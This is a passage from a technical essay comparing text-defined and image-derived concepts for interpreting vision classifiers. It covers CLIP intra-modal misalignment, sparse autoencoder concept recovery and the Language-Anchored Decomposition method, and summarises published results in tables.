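The absent stethoscope ranks first because it has the larger weight and every photograph scores about 0.47 on it. Subtracting each concept's average score over the dataset would rank the flashing light first and shift each class total only by a constant. This problem affects an SAE less because most of its activations are exactly zero, and a feature with zero activation contributes nothing.

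It is unclear whether the common part explains the real ambulance example. If the stethoscope still ranked high after its average score was subtracted, the association would be in the image embeddings themselves.

### How many photographs is a word worth?

The fairest way to compare the two sources is to make one vector for a concept from a word and another from photographs, then use both on the same image embeddings. Classification allows this comparison because zero-shot classification uses a text vector for each class, and few-shot classification can use the average embedding of a few photographs of that class.

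Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, compared using words with using labelled photographs to classify a simple collection of cat and dog images. CLIP was 99.6% accurate with words. With photographs, it was 84.2% accurate when given one of each animal and 99.7% accurate when given sixteen of each.

A similar pattern appears across 11 harder datasets, although the figures come from two papers. *Cross the Gap* (Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 75.1% for zero-shot classification with a base-sized SigLIP. Herzog and Wang also tested a base-sized SigLIP, using the average of a few photographs to represent each class. Accuracy was 57.3% with one photograph per class, 68.6% with two, 76.3% with four and 82.5% with sixteen. On these figures, classifying with class names is slightly less accurate than using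 four photographs per class.

A single photograph of a dog also contains a sofa, a camera angle and a certain light, and its embedding reflects all of them. Averaging the embeddings of many dog photographs cancels the details they don't share. The embedding of the word "dog" doesn't contain those details in the first place, but it can't be improved by adding photographs.

The name of a body part may replace fewer photographs than a class name does, because captions mention parts less reliably. The next table lists these results alongside earlier ones. They compare images and text as sources of concepts more directly than the accuracy of whole systems does, although most of them also vary something besides the source.

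| Study | Measure | Result with words | Result with images | Better source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues | CIFAR-100 accuracy | 60.0% | 52.0% | words, but with three times as many concepts |
| Schmalwasser and colleagues | accuracy of the correct rule on artificial shapes | 54% | 21% with unrelated images, 100% with labelled task images | depends on the images |
| Koishigarina and colleagues | linking colours to objects in artificial scenes | 58% | 96% | images |
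| Herzog and Wang | telling cats from dogs | 99.6% | 84.2% with one photo each, 99.7% with sixteen | words, unless there are many photos |
| Mistretta and colleagues; Herzog and Wang | SigLIP accuracy on 11 datasets | 75.1% | 57.3% with one photo each, 82.5% with sixteen | images, from about four photos |

The tests with coloured objects and artificial shapes come closest to measuring concept faithfulness, but the two figures in the colour test are for different tasks, choosing between two captions and naming a colour.

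In every case where concepts taken from images clearly outperform those defined by text, the images are labelled. The labels identify which photographs contain the property, so averaging or training can isolate it. DCBM and DN-CBM form their concepts without such labels. A cluster of crops contains whatever has similar CLIP embeddings, so the results for labelled images may not apply to these methods.

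### Can CLIP compare images with images?

CLIP's loss compares images only with texts, not with other images. Mistretta and colleagues argue that similarities between images are therefore unreliable, a problem they call intra-modal misalignment. Two image embeddings that are each 73 degrees from the same caption's embedding could point in the same direction or be almost 146 degrees apart. If the argument is right, it weakens the case for image-level concepts, because the clustering that produces them relies on these similarities.

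They tested it by turning an image comparison into a comparison between text and images. With CLIP's weights frozen, they searched for an artificial word that brought the text embedding of "a photo of" plus that word as close as possible to a photograph's embedding. They then used this text embedding, instead of the photograph's own, to search a collection for images of the same class. Averaged over 15 datasets, mean average precision, which is higher when the right images are ranked first, rose from 39.2 to 41.2 for a base-sized CLIP and from 52.0 to 55.3 for a larger one.

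The inversion doesn't help every task. For zero-shot classification, which already compares images with texts, inverting the photographs reduced accuracy from 61.9% to 56.4% on the smaller model. Mistretta and colleagues see this as evidence that comparisons across modalities work better than comparisons within one.

Herzog and Wang dispute both the theory and the interpretation. A photograph has to fit many captions at once, which leaves it much less freedom than a single caption does. Take as many text embeddings as there are dimensions, and stack them as the rows of a matrix T. If S holds their similarities to all the images, and the columns of X are the image embeddings, then

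$$S = TX \quad\Rightarrow\quad X = T^{-1}S$$

The similarities to texts therefore determine every image embedding, and with it every similarity between images. Herzog and Wang say that T is invertible if its rows are all different, but the rows must be linearly independent. With CLIP's many captions, it should be easy to find enough that give linearly independent rows.

The proof shows less than it seems to, because training only pushes the similarities in S towards useful values. Suppose that two captions differ by 0.001 along some direction, and two photographs differ by 0.5 along it. At CLIP's final temperature, the photographs' difference changes the odds of one caption over the other by only about 5%, but it lowers the cosine between the photographs by 0.125. The loss could therefore leave such a direction almost unconstrained, even though the algebra determines it exactly.

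Their experiments are more persuasive. On the cats and dogs, CLIP's retrieval score was 99.3 for text queries and 87.1 for image queries. DINOv2 and DINOv3 scored even lower with image queries, at 81.8 and 84.3, and a missing image-to-image loss can't explain their low scores because they learn from images alone. Herzog and Wang attribute the low image-query scores to the ambiguity of the task rather than to misalignment, since a user who submits a photograph might want the same animal, the same pose or the same room.

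They propose that inversion helps for a different reason. Representing a photograph as one artificial word would keep its main subject and discard the rest, which helps on a test that depends only on the main subject. They reproduced this effect without inversion. They embedded the ImageNet class names, found the directions in which those text embeddings vary most, and compared the images along only these directions, which numbered half the embedding's dimension.

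| Model | Image-to-image loss in training | Ordinary image comparison | After inversion | Along class-name directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base size | no | 41.6 | 42.9 | 49.0 |
| SigLIP | no | 57.2 | 60.0 | 62.8 |
| SLIP | yes | 35.6 | 35.7 | 39.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | yes | 58.6 | – | 64.4 |

These are average retrieval scores over 13 datasets. Comparing images along the class-name directions beat inversion for all three models that have results for both methods. Inversion scored higher with SigLIP on Paris landmarks, by 79.1 to 78.4, although Herzog and Wang say that the class-name directions won on every dataset. Using these directions helped SigLIP 2 about as much as SigLIP, so the benefit doesn't depend on whether training included an image-to-image loss.

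The results for SLIP partly support the other side. SLIP, which adds an image-to-image loss to CLIP's objective, barely improved with inversion, and Mistretta and colleagues conclude that this loss reduces the misalignment. However, SLIP is a much weaker model on some of these datasets, scoring about 5 for retrieval on photographs of cars compared with CLIP's 25 or so, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

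Mistretta and colleagues also tested the role of the modality gap by training CLIP further on MSCOCO at a temperature of 1, which closed the gap. Inversion then lowered the retrieval score from 27.0 to 24.2, whereas after similar training at a temperature of 0.01 it raised the score slightly, from 39.3 to 40.2. They take this as a sign that closing the gap reduces the misalignment. But the score for ordinary image comparison fell from 39.3 to 27.0 when the gap closed, so closing it gave no practical benefit. The higher temperature may simply have damaged the embeddings.

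Herzog and Wang say their experiments don't disprove intra-modal misalignment, but the results do weaken it as an objection to image-level concepts. In image-only classification with sixteen examples per class, using averaged SigLIP embeddings gave 82.5% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for DINOv2. The models were trained on different data, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of their training losses, but CLIP-style training can evidently produce embeddings that work well for comparing images.

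Image-level concepts are still ambiguous. A cluster of similar crops may share a subject, a background or a style, and the clustering does not favour the one a reader would name. Restricting the comparison to class-name directions would favour subjects over other content. When Herzog and Wang used this restriction to find driving scenes with the same weather, the retrieval score fell by 2.3 points, and for the same time of day it fell by 1.0. The restriction could therefore hide a classifier's reliance on fog or darkness.

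### Can people recognise an unnamed concept?

Prasse and colleagues advise readers to give a concept's images more weight than its name, because the match between images and text may be imperfect. In one of their examples, an important concept for an ice hockey scene is named "thirds", which makes sense only to someone who knows that a game has three periods.

The images can also be ambiguous. One CUB cluster shows birds clinging upright to tree trunks. It might represent the trunk, the posture or the kind of bird that climbs trees, and looking at more images from the cluster won't show which if the three always appear together.

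In Rao and colleagues' user study, people found an SAE feature's images less consistent when the feature had a lower cosine similarity to its nearest word. The same was true of CLIP's own neurons.

So the features with the worst names also tended to have the least coherent images. This weakens the advice to rely on the images when the name is poor, at least for SAE features. The correlation doesn't show that a nearby word makes a feature coherent, because a feature that mixes several things would be both far from any single word and hard to recognise. People may also notice a shared property more easily when they have a word for it.

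Crops may be clearer than whole photographs because they contain less background. Prasse and colleagues show clusters that look coherent, such as legs or mountain ranges, but they don't ask people to interpret them in their main evaluation. A good test would show participants a cluster without its name and ask them to predict which new photographs will score high on it. Someone who thought the climbing birds represented tree trunks would then wrongly predict high scores for pictures of trunks without birds.

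### Do learned directions contain human concepts?

Human labels offer another way to check concepts that an SAE learns from images. Rocchi and colleagues compare an SAE with a concept bottleneck trained on labelled concepts, using the same image network for both. They represent each set of concepts by the region that its vectors can reach when combined with weights of zero or more. With $d_i$ for the concept vectors, this concept cone is

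$$\mathcal{C} = \Big\{\sum_i \alpha_i\,d_i \;:\; \alpha_i \ge 0\Big\}$$

If the SAE has learned human concepts, the labelled concepts' vectors should lie in or near its cone, and a few SAE features should rebuild each one. Coverage measures how much of the labelled vectors the SAE's cone can rebuild. R² measures how well a linear formula can predict the labelled concepts' scores from the SAE's activations. F1 measures whether the most active features for an image correspond to its highest-scoring labelled concepts. Alignment is the average correlation, in both direction and activation, between each feature and its best-matching labelled concept.

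| Network and data | SAE | Coverage | R² | F1 | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | trained | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | random | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| vision transformer, CUB | trained | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.092 |
| vision transformer, CUB | random | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.092 |

The random SAE has much higher coverage than the trained one because random vectors point in all directions, and positive combinations of enough of them can reach almost any point. In a plane, for example, three vectors 120 degrees apart can reach every point, while three vectors that lie close together reach only a narrow wedge. Coverage therefore increases as the vectors spread out, and Rocchi and colleagues warn against using it alone.

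R² is a more useful measure, and it shows that the trained SAE's activations contain most of the information in the labelled concepts' scores. On CUB, however, a random SAE comes close, which fits the earlier finding that random concepts can preserve an embedding's content. The low F1 scores show that the information is rarely in single features that a person could match to single labels. On CUB with the vision transformer, the trained SAE's alignment is no better than the random one's.

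The alignment measure averages over all of the SAE's features, so a meaningful feature lowers the score if it represents something nobody labelled. This conflicts with Rocchi and colleagues' own view that a good SAE should recover the labelled concepts and may find others. Taking the best-matching feature for each labelled concept would test recovery more fairly.

An SAE's settings also change the concepts it finds. When Rocchi and colleagues let more features be active at once, coverage, R² and F1 rose, but the features' directions matched the labelled concepts less well. A larger dictionary also raised coverage and R², and they recommend one about twice the size of the embedding. An explanation built on an SAE therefore depends partly on settings unrelated to the classifier.

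This study used a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and DINOv2, none of which has a text encoder, so there was no modality gap between images and words. Image-level concepts can evidently differ from human ones even without that gap. The bottleneck may also be a poor reference, because its labels are incomplete and its scores may contain leaked information.

### Fitting named concepts to a classifier

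Some methods use both images and text. PCBM-ReD, from Gong and colleagues, finds its concepts in images but scores new photographs with the embeddings of the concepts' names.

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) combines the sources in the opposite order. Its method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), explains an existing image classifier without retraining it. A language model generates 25 phrases for each class, such as "pointy ears" and "green eyes" for a cat. To estimate where each phrase applies, LAD lays a grid over the image, typically seven cells by seven, draws a small red circle around one location at a time, and computes the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the marked image and the phrase.

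These cosines form a matrix S with a row for each location and a column for each phrase. If A holds the classifier's own activations at the same locations, LAD looks for a matrix W of non-negative concept vectors such that

$$A \approx S\,W^{\top}$$

Ordinary non-negative matrix factorisation learns both S and W, and someone has to name the results afterwards. LAD keeps S fixed, so each vector has a name from the start.

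Two locations and one channel of the classifier show how a vector gets its values (the numbers are invented):

| Location | Score for "pointy ears" | Score for "green eyes" | Classifier's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ear | 0.30 | 0.20 | 3 |
| eye | 0.20 | 0.30 | 2 |

The only exact solution gives this channel a weight of 10 for "pointy ears" and 0 for "green eyes", since 0.30 × 10 = 3 and 0.20 × 10 = 2. LAD finds weights for every channel this way, using thousands of locations and an approximate fit.

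For a new photograph, LAD reuses the same concept vectors and computes how much of each is present from the classifier's activations alone, without CLIP. Errors in CLIP's scores can therefore give a vector the wrong name, but they can't directly change the amounts computed for a new image.

Akash and colleagues compare LAD with three methods that learn unnamed concepts from the classifier's activations. Insertion measures how well the most important concepts restore the prediction, and deletion measures how much removing them damages it. Higher scores are better for both.

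| Method | Insertion, ImageNet | Deletion, ImageNet | Deletion, Places365 | Deletion, retinal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.880 | 0.954 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.919 | 0.863 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.828 | 0.850 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.631 | 0.455 |

Text-anchored concepts can therefore match or beat image-level concepts on model faithfulness. FACE is better at deletion on everyday photographs, while LAD is better on retinal images and at insertion. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that only image-level concepts allow true interpretability. However, LAD isn't a pure text method, since its vectors come from fitting image activations.

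The insertion scores are close together, and deletion separates the methods better. Insertion may be an easy task because each set of concepts describes images of a single class, so restoring little more than the average activation for that class could be enough to restore the prediction.

When Akash and colleagues let the method learn S as well, its deletion score on ImageNet fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that language helps the method find concepts that matter to the classifier. But FACE scores 0.939 without any language, so words aren't necessary for a high score. The experiment also removes the words and lets the coefficients vary at the same time, so either change could have lowered the score. Keeping S fixed but filling it with CLIP's scores for phrases from an unrelated class would test whether the right words matter.

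None of these scores measures concept faithfulness. The vector named "pointy ears" could represent fur around the head and still pass the deletion test, as long as the classifier uses it. LAD's refitting might weaken the link to the name, because the amount of "pointy ears" in a new photograph no longer has to agree with CLIP's score for the phrase. Akash and colleagues consider this an advantage because it lets the classifier's activations suppress concepts that CLIP wrongly suggested.

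The retinal images could be used for a stronger test. In a case of age-related macular degeneration, the concept "drusen-like structures" pointed to yellow deposits typical of the disease. One well-chosen image can't establish how often this happens, but eye specialists could mark the deposits in a few hundred photographs, including some from healthy eyes, and check whether the concept's score rises and falls with them.
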